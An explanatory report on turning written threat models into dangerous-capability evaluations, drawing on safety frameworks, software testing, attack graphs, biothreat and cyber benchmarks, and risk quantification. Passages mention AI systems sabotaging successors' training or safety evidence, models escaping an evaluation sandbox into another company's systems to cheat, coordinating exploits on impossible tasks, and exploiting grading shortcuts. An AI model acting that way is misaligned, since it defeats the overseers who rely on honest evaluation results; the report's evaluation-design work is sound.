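# Generating dangerous-capability evaluations automatically from written threat models

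## What threat models, dangerous-capability evaluations and specification-based tests are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or substantially help with, a step towards serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some government institutes and independent firms run their own. Each test is, or should be, based on a threat model, which is a written account of who could cause the harm, with what resources, by which steps and with what result. So far, specialists have mostly turned threat models into evaluations by hand. Software engineers have worked for decades on automating a similar task, deriving tests from a specification, which is a written statement of what a system must do. How much of their experience applies to threat models depends on how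 closely a threat model resembles a specification.

### What a threat model contains

A full threat model names an actor, the actor's resources, the steps, the target and the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives compressed examples in its list of capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer should strengthen its safeguards). Two of these thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, and neither names a target. In the threshold for known kinds of weapon, the actor is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The steps are making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, and the harm is potentially catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons is more detailed. The actor is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent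 PhDs, and the harm must be on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This threshold also includes a baseline, which is that without the AI model the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The actor in a threat model can also be an AI system. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems with extensive access inside an AI company. These systems could sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence that staff use to judge safety.

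Descriptions of actors can be quite exact. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, defines the outside attackers whom a developer must plan to keep out as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have their own attack infrastructure but no prior access to the organisation. This description is specific enough for a test-writer to work from, unlike "a malicious group".

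The baseline matters because the quantity of interest is uplift, the improvement that an AI model gives an actor over what other tools would allow. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS is a Washington think tank) recommends that evaluators state what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which physical constraints remain. It is easy to test the wrong step. Language models write fluent phishing emails, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no matching jump in reported phishing after the release of ChatGPT. One count did drop suddenly when a free provider of internet domain names shut down, which suggests that writing the emails had never been the hard part. (They allow that slow adoption could also explain the figures, which end before 2025.)

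### How developers use evaluations to make decisions

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, legislators in California, New York and the EU then built on the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic a framework should follow as a set of if-then pairs. If a risk indicator measured by an evaluation reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot manage this should pause.

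The EU's Code follows much the same logic. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that signs the Code identifies the risks that its model could pose and writes scenarios for each. It evaluates the model, works out the pathways by which harm could occur, and estimates probability and severity. (The drafters call the work on pathways "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.) The company then compares the result with a series of risk tiers. These must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed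 until it has reduced the risk.

Real thresholds are often too vague for this scheme. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Someone therefore still has to decide which tasks and scores would show that a model can "significantly help", even if a machine writes the tasks.

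### What current evaluations look like

The simplest evaluations are question sets. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, according to a November 2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 included long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat.

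Agent tasks require the target model (the AI model under evaluation) to do something rather than describe it. Each task consists of instructions, an environment and tools. For example, Anthropic's cyber tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines in which the model had to carry out a long operation across many hosts. Scores also depend on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the harness can determine whether a capability appears at all. The token budget can have the same effect. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Evaluators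 use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's best performance.

In a human uplift study, researchers give people the same task with and without an AI model and compare the results. CSIS reports two such studies in biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether participants completed the multi-stage work. Both results can be right, since writing a protocol and carrying it out are different steps. Which result is more relevant to the danger depends on which step is the obstacle for the actor in the threat model.

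### Why developers want to automate the writing

Good evaluations take a lot of expert time. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with three outside organisations and 23 private hacking challenges with the security firm Irregular. The European Commission's chapter gives a PhD, three years of relevant work or something equivalent as the indicative qualification for evaluators, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The work also recurs. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including its threat models and evaluation evidence, and companies that sign the Code must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life.

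Tests also become saturated as models improve. Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer measure further improvement. CSIS cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models had exceeded expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests by 2025, and that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete alone was doubling every few months.

If test questions or answers appear in the training data, or an agent can find them online, a high score may also reflect memory or an online search. For this reason, OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

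A generator, the program or language model that writes the evaluation, could in principle supply new tasks whenever the old ones saturate or leak. The closest precedent is in software testing.

### Testing software against a specification

Specification-based testing starts from a document that states what a system must do. Engineers derive tests from the document, each with an input and the output that the specification requires. A test oracle decides whether the actual output is right, and its decision gives the verdict, pass or fail. (In AI evaluation the oracle is the grader, and finding a reliable one is a problem in itself.)

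Model-based testing is the derivation of tests by algorithm from a formal description of behaviour. Pretschner, Prenninger and colleagues (2005), in *One Evaluation of Model-Based Testing and its Automation*, applied it to a controller for the entertainment network in cars. The controller keeps a registry of connected devices, such as the CD changer and the navigation system. Its requirements existed as informal diagrams of the messages that pass between devices. The engineers turned these diagrams into an executable description, essentially a set of linked state machines with 104 transitions. A program searched the description for possible runs, each of which gave a sequence of inputs and expected outputs, and a second program translated the runs into real network signals. At the end of each test, the engineers downloaded the controller's registry and compared it with the one the description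 predicted.

The formal description helped more than the automation did. Building the description was enough to expose inconsistencies and omissions in the requirements. Tests derived from it then found significantly more errors in the requirements than tests that engineers wrote directly from the documents, although both kinds found about the same number of programming errors. Tests derived by a program did no better than the same number derived by a person, and six times as many automatic tests found only 11% more errors. The study covered only one controller, and Pretschner and colleagues warn that the findings may not generalise. They also point out that, with any such method, the tests cannot check what the engineers leave out of the description.

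### Where the analogy breaks

Engineers build a system to meet its specification, so when the car controller's registry differed from the predicted one, there was an error to correct in the controller or in the requirements. A threat model describes an outsider's plan, which nobody designed the target model to follow, so a mismatch between them need not be an error. The target model may help someone cause the same harm by a route that the threat model's writers never considered, and a real attacker who finds one step blocked can try another. Passing every test is decent evidence that the controller meets its specification, but failing every task is evidence only that the target model could not carry out this plan with this harness and this budget. Gaps in a threat model are also harder to repair, because its writer can rarely ask the attacker what they would do, whereas an engineer can ask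 the customer what the system should do.

AI models have something closer to a specification. Companies that sign the Code must document how they intend a model to operate, including the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse. Many people call this document a "model specification". Tests derived from it would check whether the model refuses a dangerous request. A capability evaluation measures what the model could do if it did not refuse, so the European Commission's chapter provides for evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations.

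Failure also has opposite meanings in the two kinds of test. In software testing it indicates a defect, while on a dangerous-capability task it is the good result, because success indicates danger. A fault in the test itself, such as a missing file, therefore has different consequences in each case.

| What happens | If the test is sound | If the test is broken |
|---|---|---|
| A program fails a software test | The program has a defect | False alarm; an engineer looks into it and repairs the test |
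| A target model fails a dangerous-capability task | The model lacks the capability, at this level of elicitation | False negative; the capability may be present and nobody has a reason to look |

A model will fail a broken or unsolvable task even if it has the dangerous capability being tested, so the failure looks like evidence that it lacks the capability. The nearest equivalent in software is a test that passes whatever the program does, which can also go unnoticed for years.

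Unsolvable tasks lower a model's score and can keep it under a threshold it would otherwise reach. Suppose a developer treats a capability as present if the model solves half of 40 tasks, but 10 of the tasks are unsolvable. A model that solves 60% of the other 30 solves 18 tasks, so it scores 45% and stays under the threshold. In general, if a fraction *b* of the tasks is unsolvable and the model solves a share *p* of the rest, its score is *p*(1 − *b*). To reach a threshold *t*, the model must solve at least *t*/(1 − *b*) of the solvable tasks, which in this example is two-thirds instead of one-half. Where a task has several dependent steps, one missing file near the start can hide the model's ability to do all the later ones.

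OpenAI considers broken problems common enough to treat as a standard risk to validity, and lists wrong reference answers, ambiguous prompts, missing files, unreliable services and unfair scoring among the causes. The EU chapter asks for engineering support specifically to find bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. Faults can also raise scores. METR, an evaluation organisation, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. But people have much more reason to check an alarming score than a reassuring one.

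Impossible tasks can also lead models to cheat. CSIS cites a timeline of the Hugging Face incident, according to which models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks before the incident to coordinate exploits and cheat when given tasks that were accidentally impossible.

### Three degrees of automation

The term "automatic generation" covers methods that differ widely in how much they automate. The least automated is template filling, in which a person writes a task with gaps and a program fills them with a different network layout, file name or set of numbers each time. The person also decides which step of the threat model the task tests and how to grade it. New variants reduce the problem of leaked answers but do little about saturation, because they tend to be about as hard as the original. Any fault in the template also appears in every variant.

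With whole-task generation, people supply the threat model and the generator writes the instructions, the environment and the grader. The automatic tests of the car controller come closest to this, but there engineers had already done the interpretation by building the formal description by hand and choosing the rules for selecting runs. The algorithm then followed both exactly. A language model that works from a threat model in ordinary prose has to interpret it itself. A reviewer can still compare a finished task with the threat model and check whether it tests the intended step.

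Checking that the tasks match the threat model is much less useful when the generator also writes the threat model. The tasks may match the text even though the text omits the most plausible route to harm, or describes one that no actor would bother with. A reviewer then needs evidence from outside the generator, such as the incident databases, literature reviews and expert interviews that the European Commission's chapter lists for risk analysis in general.

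## Turning the written threat model into a structure that tests can be derived from

Engineers had to rewrite the car controller's requirements as linked state machines before a program could derive tests from them. A threat model written in ordinary prose needs a similar conversion. A language model could write a task directly from the prose, but without a list of steps to compare the task with, a reviewer couldn't easily see which steps the task leaves out.

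*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a sample threat model in which the actors are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups, so the sample proposes testing whether the AI model can give expert advice on them. This inference is reasonable, but the sample names only one barrier and doesn't list the steps in the group's plan, so a reader cannot tell how much of the plan the test covers.

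### An example: payroll fraud

An invented threat model for payroll fraud is short enough to convert in full:

> A small group with no technical staff could use an AI model to steal salaries from a company. The group would first identify a payroll clerk. It would then either send the clerk a convincing forged request to change an employee's bank details, trying again if the clerk refuses, or obtain the clerk's login and change the details itself. Finally, it would quickly withdraw a significant sum.

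Some of the wording is vague ("convincing", "significant"), but the plan is clear enough to draw as an attack graph, a diagram of the states in a threat and the steps between them. This graph has five states connected by six steps: A, the start; B, payroll clerk identified; C, clerk's login obtained; D, bank account changed; and E, money withdrawn.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| A→B | The group finds out who handles the payroll |
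| B→B | The clerk refuses a forged request, and the group tries again |
| B→D | The clerk accepts a forged request |
| B→C | The group obtains the clerk's login |
| C→D | The group uses the login to change the bank details |
| D→E | The group withdraws the money |

Two routes lead from B to D, one through the forged request and one through the login, and the group can return to B any number of times before it takes either. Even this small graph involves some interpretation. It allows a group to try the login after the clerk refuses a request, because both steps start from B, but the text does not specify whether the group can do that.

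### What each structure keeps and loses

An attack chain puts the stages of an attack in a single order. The five stages in OpenAI's biological tests form such a chain, running from ideation to release according to the company's description, quoted by Stelling and colleagues. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so results on separate stages give some information about the whole. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agent tasks in biology, follows the design principle that tasks should correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that together they help to estimate whether a model could complete the pathway.

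However, a chain cannot represent alternative routes. Suppose an evaluator writes the payroll fraud as A→B→C→D→E, and the target model fails every task on obtaining the login. The evaluator would conclude that the model cannot get the group to the money, even if it could do so without the login by writing excellent forged requests. The chain structure causes this false negative, so better tasks on the same chain would not correct it.

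A hierarchy sorts activities under headings and subheadings. In the payroll example, a heading such as "changing the account" would include both forging a request and obtaining the login, so neither would be left out. A hierarchy can also include activities with no fixed place in the order, such as avoiding detection. But it does not record that two activities are alternatives, or that one must come before another. A score of 50% under "changing the account" could mean that the model forges requests perfectly but cannot obtain logins, which is enough for the fraud. It could also mean that the model manages half of each, which may not be enough.

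An attack graph preserves the order of steps, the alternatives and any repetition. It takes more work to build, and a graph with loops has unlimited paths, so someone has to choose which paths to test. A simple graph also cannot show that a step needs two things at once.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault tree as starting from an unwanted outcome and working backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree works forward from a first event to its possible consequences. In the payroll example, the unwanted outcome is "money withdrawn". This requires both changed bank details and an account from which the group can withdraw. Changing the details requires either an accepted request or the clerk's login. Working backward draws attention to the receiving account, which the written threat model never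 mentions. However, a standard fault tree does not represent repetition, so it leaves out "trying again".

The attack graph is usually the best of these structures for generating tasks, because each step in it represents getting from one state to the next, and a task tests whether a model can get someone through that step. A fault tree is also useful for finding requirements that the written threat model leaves out.

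### A hierarchy built by experts

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, a project of the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, provides a detailed public account of how to turn the threat of bacterial attacks into test questions. The first of its three papers, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), sets out a five-level hierarchy. Categories are broad areas of activity, elements are their parts, and tasks are the adversary's specific activities within an element, not test items. Queries are questions an adversary might ask to complete a task, and prompts are the exact words an evaluator gives the AI model.

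Their main argument for a hierarchy is that a flat list of questions can hide danger. A model might fail 75% of the questions, while its answers to the other 25% amount to fairly complete instructions for one part of an attack. They also imagine two models that take the same 100 questions, in ten groups of ten. One answers four questions in every group and scores 40. The other answers every question in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. The scores are similar, but the risks are different, and which model is more dangerous depends on what the five groups are about.

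The first two papers describe people doing the work at each stage. The second, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), covers the prompts.

| Stage | Who did it, or where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the hierarchy | The research team, from earlier work and the literature | A draft for comment |
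| Final categories and elements | The team, after comments from ten biosecurity experts | 9 categories, 27 elements |
| Tasks | The same ten experts | 117 tasks after removal of duplicates |
| Queries | Seven experts and eight non-experts | 2,991 queries |
| Screening of queries | Project researchers, in two rounds | 1,361 queries |
| Candidate prompts | Web-based writing, red teaming (people playing the adversary) and existing benchmarks | More than 7,000 candidates |
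| Screening of prompts | Removal of duplicates, a check for uplift, quality control | 1,010 prompts |

The ten experts who listed the tasks also marked each one as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both. They noted whether it applied to every attack or only to certain agents, objectives or pathways, and guessed how much an AI model could help with it, from "none" to "extensive". The team used these guesses to decide how many people would write queries for each task. Every task had at least three writers, including one expert, and tasks rated "extensive" had five, including two experts. The non-experts were mostly graduate students with little background in biology. The team included them because an adversary without training would ask different questions from a microbiologist.

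Screening removed more than half of the queries. Researchers cut those that made no sense, that a person could easily answer without AI, or that applied to terrorism in general. They also merged duplicates and set aside some queries that were specific enough to serve as prompts. Screening removed an even larger share of the prompts, over 85%. A language model could write 7,000 candidates in an afternoon, but they would still need screening. Merging duplicates is easy to automate, but checking for uplift is harder because a person or an automated system has to try to find the answer with ordinary search tools.

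Ackerman and colleagues began with what they called a biothreat chain. They changed the word to "schema" after the experts' review showed that the process often had feedback loops and several alternative pathways, because "chain" implied a straight line. The published schema is still a nested list. It sets out seven alternative pathways under one element, and the experts' labels identify tasks that depend on a pathway, but it doesn't show where a loop starts or which task leads to which. The list is detailed enough for writing separate questions, but a generator that had to build an agent task out of several steps would need to work out their order.

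Ackerman and colleagues restrict the ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and they withhold the details of four of the nine categories. An attack graph of the same threat would be the most useful structure for a generator, but it would be even more sensitive and harder to share because it would also show which tasks an adversary could skip.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of ways to misuse AI systems in biology, criticises the framework for concentrating on tasks and argues that it lacks an explicit scale for how far an answer escalates from general information towards practical help. The catalogue's own scale has four levels: refusal, general educational discussion, a breakdown into abstract steps, and reasoning tied to tools that resembles a workable procedure.

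The criticism is fair to the first paper, which produces queries but does not grade answers, though it is less fair to the project as a whole. In the pilot, reported in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 15 experts rated 942 answers by hand because the prompts have no answer key. Two of their five scales cover how complete an answer is for carrying out the task and how hazardous it would be to the public. The four-level scale also has a weakness for measuring capability, because its lowest level is refusal, so a model that could do the work but declines gets the same score as a safe one.

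Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. To their knowledge, nobody on the project had ever planned a biological attack, so the schema rests on past cases and deduction, and a determined adversary may find a route that the experts did not. They therefore recommend combining the questions with red teaming.

Experts still led this kind of work in late 2026. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on hazardous biological design, condensed international guidelines, American executive orders and the EU's AI Act into a taxonomy of eight risk categories. Two computational biologists then led the scenario design, with language models only as assistants. Regulations are a convenient source because they already come in categories, but they contain much less about how an actor would cause harm than about what authorities want to prevent.

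### Choosing attack chains and finding their bottlenecks

Attackers have left far more evidence in cybersecurity than in biology, so a cyber threat model can start from real incidents. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They then divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's actions on the target, using a standard chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

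An evaluator can keep some alternatives without drawing a graph by writing several chains. For the payroll fraud, one chain could cover the forged request and another the stolen login. The evaluator would have to write the shared steps twice, and neither chain would show a group retrying a request or switching routes.

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to focus their tests on bottlenecks, which they define as phases that require at least 10% of an attack's total resources. To find them, they chose 13 attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, that had done or could have done exceptional damage. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. The experts then commented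 on each other's figures and could revise their own. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each phase's share of the attack's total cost.

The most common bottleneck was weaponization, the preparation of malware or other tools for the attack. It was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Across all phases there were 34 bottlenecks, or about 2.6 per attack. That is a useful reduction from seven phases, although the 10% threshold is lenient. If resources were split equally among the seven phases, each would take 14% and count as a bottleneck. The averages also come from few cases, so a single attack can shift them. Including the SolarWinds attack of 2020 raises the average share for the attacker's final actions from 11% to 17.6%.

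A more serious limitation for other threat models is that the estimates describe what is expensive for a Google security expert. Obtaining a clerk's login might be a small part of that expert's budget, but it could stop the whole plan for a group with no technical staff. An evaluator who applied this survey's bottlenecks to the payroll group could test the wrong steps. The actor's skills therefore have to be attached to each step in the structure, not only stated at the top of the threat model.

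The team selected 50 private hacking challenges from the library of an outside firm, Pattern Labs, and matched them to the skills that the bottlenecks required, rather than generating tasks from the bottlenecks. Mapping existing evaluations onto the chain was still useful because it showed what they missed. Many tested the exploitation of software flaws, but few tested reconnaissance, evading detection or keeping access to a system after breaking in. A generator could start from such a list of gaps.

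### From steps to a quantified risk

The SaferAI method, from the organisation where Murray and colleagues work, begins with scenarios and ends with an estimate of harm, for example in dollars per year. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of actor, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for actors who make little or no use of AI.
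4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that provide evidence about what an AI model adds.
5. Ask experts how a given result on an indicator would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution for the total risk, by running many simulations with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

The second step is the important one for deriving tests. In its simplest form, with single numbers in place of ranges, the expected harm per year is

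*R* = *N* × *a* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ) × *H*

where *N* is the number of actors, *a* is the number of attempts that each makes in a year, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of success at each step given success at the ones before, and *H* is the harm from one successful attack.

Suppose, in the payroll fraud example, that 20 groups each make five attempts a year by forged request. They identify the right clerk 90% of the time, the clerk accepts the request 20% of the time, and the withdrawal works 50% of the time. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%, so 100 attempts produce nine thefts. At $10,000 each, the expected harm is $90,000 a year. If an AI model raises the clerk's acceptance rate to 40%, the harm doubles, but if it lets groups identify the right clerk every time, the harm rises by only about 11%. In general, help with a step whose chance of success is *p* can multiply the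 harm by at most 1/*p*, which is 5 for the forged request and about 1.1 for identifying the clerk. Without other information, an evaluator should test the forged request first.

This gives a second definition of a bottleneck, and Murray and colleagues suggest that likelihood may apply to more kinds of risk than DeepMind's measure of cost. The two definitions can classify the same step differently. Writing a forged request takes an hour and usually fails, so it is a bottleneck by likelihood but not by cost. Building reliable malware may be the opposite, expensive but almost certain to work for a team that can pay. Language models can reduce both kinds of obstacle, so it would be sensible to record both cost and likelihood for each step.

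The formula also shows why the loop in the attack graph matters. If the clerk accepts 20% of requests and the group can try three times, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming each try is independent and the clerk does not raise the alarm. If the chain omits the loop and the evaluation gives the target model only one attempt, it would measure 20% and understate the risk by more than half, even if the task itself is perfect.

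Capability tests largely cannot measure two of the factors, *N* and *a*, because an AI model might persuade more groups to try, or let each group try more often, without getting better at any single step. Experts have to judge how test scores relate to the remaining factors. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models in place of scarce experts, after comparing the models' estimates with those of people. They concede that there are few data on harm from AI against which to check the results, so the dollar figure is the least secure part of the method. The breakdown into steps is useful even without that figure, because it shows where the experts are most uncertain and so where a new evaluation would add most.

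### How well language models build these structures

Experts did most of the structuring described so far, and they are slow and expensive. Two recent systems use language models to construct attack paths, and their results show what goes wrong when models do this work. The evidence is indirect because neither system starts from a threat model in prose.

*ThreatCompute* (Wimbauer, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) built attack graphs for applications that run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Programs first collected data on the application's components, weaknesses and permissions. A language model, Mistral NeMo, then worked in small stages. It summarised each component, sorted the components into types, listed the aims an attacker could have for each type, and listed techniques for each aim. It chose the aims and techniques from fixed catalogues of attacker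 behaviour, one from the research organisation MITRE and one from Microsoft. It also stated what an attacker must already have achieved before using each technique.

An ordinary algorithm turned this list into a graph. It simulated attackers who moved through the system, more often to components that were easy to break into, and rejected any step that the system's layout or the stated prerequisites ruled out. Of 200 simulated attacks, 122 reached a harmful outcome, and the algorithm built the graph from those.

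Wimbauer and colleagues tested the system on a deliberately insecure application built for training purposes. The language model found 29 of the 30 techniques in the application's tutorials (97%, though the paper gives 93%). But it proposed 449 techniques, counting a technique again for each pair of components, and nobody counted how many of the others were wrong. Microsoft's catalogue has only about 48 techniques. A program that proposed all of them would have found every tutorial technique listed in the catalogue, so the result is weak evidence that the language model understood the application.

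The fixed catalogues keep the language model from inventing techniques, but they also keep any method they don't list out of the graph. Omissions in the source data can leave techniques out too. Techniques for collecting and stealing data were rare in the graphs because the description of the system did not say where sensitive data was. A language model working from a written threat model would have the same problem with the bank account missing from the payroll text.

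The second system provides a more direct measure of whether language models can connect steps. In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined what an AI agent's tools can actually do, rather than what they are described as doing. They made 14 altered versions of ten real agents, each with one or two hidden paths by which a secret, such as a password, could leak. For each path they recorded seven facts, including where the secret came from, where it left, and the sequence of operations in between. They then compared their system with language models that read the code unaided.

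The language models did well overall. With the best of three prompting methods for each agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.903 out of 1, against 0.980 for ACaM. The language models were close to ACaM on six of the seven facts, but they got the seventh, the full sequence, wrong 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. They reliably named the start and end of a path but dropped steps in the middle. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, scored slightly lower overall, at 0.888, so a larger model doesn't obviously solve the problem, although newer models may do better.

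ACaM avoids most of these errors by using a conventional program to trace how data moves through the code and a language model only for narrow questions about meaning, such as whether a condition checks the user's privileges. The language model's answers can add to the program's findings but cannot override them. When Santra and colleagues ran ACaM 15 times, at most 2% of its findings about each agent changed between runs.

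A threat model in prose is a less reliable starting point, because no program can trace the steps of a plan through English sentences as it can trace data through code. The nearest substitute is to have the language model work in small stages, as ThreatCompute does, and to check the finished graph with a program where possible. For instance, the program can confirm that an attacker can reach every state from the start and can get from every state to the harm.

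Those checks would not catch the most likely error, judging by ACaM's results. If a language model drops state C from the payroll graph, the route through the login becomes a direct step from B to D. The graph already has a step from B to D, for the forged request, so the two routes merge into one. Every remaining state still connects to the start and to the harm, so the graph looks complete. A generator working from it would write tasks about forged requests but none about obtaining a login. To catch the error, a reviewer has to return to the source text and look for the step in the graph that matches "obtain the clerk's login".

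## Finding ambiguity and gaps in the threat model

Comparing an attack graph with its source text reveals dropped steps only if the text is clear and complete. If it isn't, the generator must choose an interpretation before writing a task, and the task then tests that interpretation even if the threat model's author meant something else. Requirements engineers know this problem well because companies write nearly all their software requirements in ordinary language.

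### Kinds of defect

The payroll text contains most of the defects that requirements engineers distinguish. The clerk's "login" has two possible meanings, a username and password or a session already open on the clerk's computer. The reference of "the details" is unclear, because the group could be changing the employee's bank details or the details of the login. "A significant sum" is vague, because nobody can tell what amount counts as significant. The text also omits the bank account that would receive the money. It doesn't contradict itself, but it would if a later sentence stated that the group never contacts anyone at the company.

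Some of these defects are harmless. Hardly anyone would take "the details" to mean the login, because changing a password moves no money. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, call an ambiguity nocuous when different readers interpret the text differently. Chantree and colleagues argued in 2006 that ambiguity in this sense depends on the readers as well as the text. A phrase that fraud investigators all read the same way may therefore become nocuous once a language model reads it too. Nocuous ambiguity is hard for readers to notice because each sees one meaning and has no reason to ask about another.

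Even the word "if" can create ambiguity. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, showed 12 conditional clauses to 104 people who work with requirements, who interpreted them differently. In the payroll text, the group tries again "if the clerk refuses". One reader may conclude that the group stops once the clerk accepts, while another may think it can then send a request for another employee's salary.

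### What a program can flag

In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016), Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues define a requirements smell as a sign of a possible defect that has a specific location in the text and a specific detection method. Their simple program searched documents from three companies and a university course for eight smells, mostly using word lists and grammatical analysis. They then checked 616 of its warnings by hand.

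| Smell | Example | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "user friendly" | 96% |
| Loopholes, unverifiable terms, ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "as far as possible", "sufficient", "significant" | 70–81% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | "more exact", "highest" | About 50% |
| Negative statements and vague pronouns | "must not", "which" | 25–33% |

Many false alarms occurred because the program did not take context into account. It flagged "more than 1 second" as a comparative, although a requirement should have a measurable limit. A language model could probably filter out most mistakes of that kind. The program missed relatively few of the smells it was built to detect. It found 174 of the 200 that the researchers found by reading four documents.

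Nocuous ambiguity is harder to detect than a suspicious word because the program has to predict how readers' interpretations will differ. Femmer and colleagues list an earlier tool by Chantree and colleagues that looks for only one grammatical form of ambiguity, as in "basic laboratory training and equipment", where "basic" may or may not describe the equipment. The tool found at most 58% of the cases.

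Word lists cannot detect omissions. On the payroll text, a smell detector would probably flag "convincing", "quickly" and "significant", but it could not flag the missing bank account because the text contains no word for it to match. Femmer and colleagues also compared their smells with 381 defects that students had recorded in reviews. The smells pointed to some confusing sentences and unmeasurable requirements, but many other defects had no corresponding smell. They note that it is very difficult to judge whether a document is complete without knowing its subject.

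Language models know a lot about most subjects, which should help them find gaps in a threat model, but their reviews may still be incomplete. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests them on real design proposals for open-source software such as Linux and Python. An AI agent reads the proposal, the code and earlier proposals, then lists problems and suggests revisions. Judges compare its list with the points the project's maintainers raised in their public review. The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. The score doesn't credit valid problems that the maintainers overlooked, so the agents may have found more than it shows. But even combined, the 23 agents' lists missed 35.6% of the maintainers' points. The agents did worst on questions of scope, rationale and high-level design.

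One of these proposals was for scheduling groups of programs that must all run at the same time. It didn't specify whether one group could start if another group in the same application couldn't, which is an ordinary omission. It also had a design flaw that better wording would not have fixed. It clearly stated that the scheduler would reserve machines for one program at a time, but under this design two groups could each hold half the machines and wait forever for the rest, which was the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

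### Threshold wording in safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks contain both subjective language and loopholes, as requirements engineers use those terms. Their thresholds rely on subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues also found loopholes such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in provisions for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, so their thresholds can change meaning when another company releases a model.

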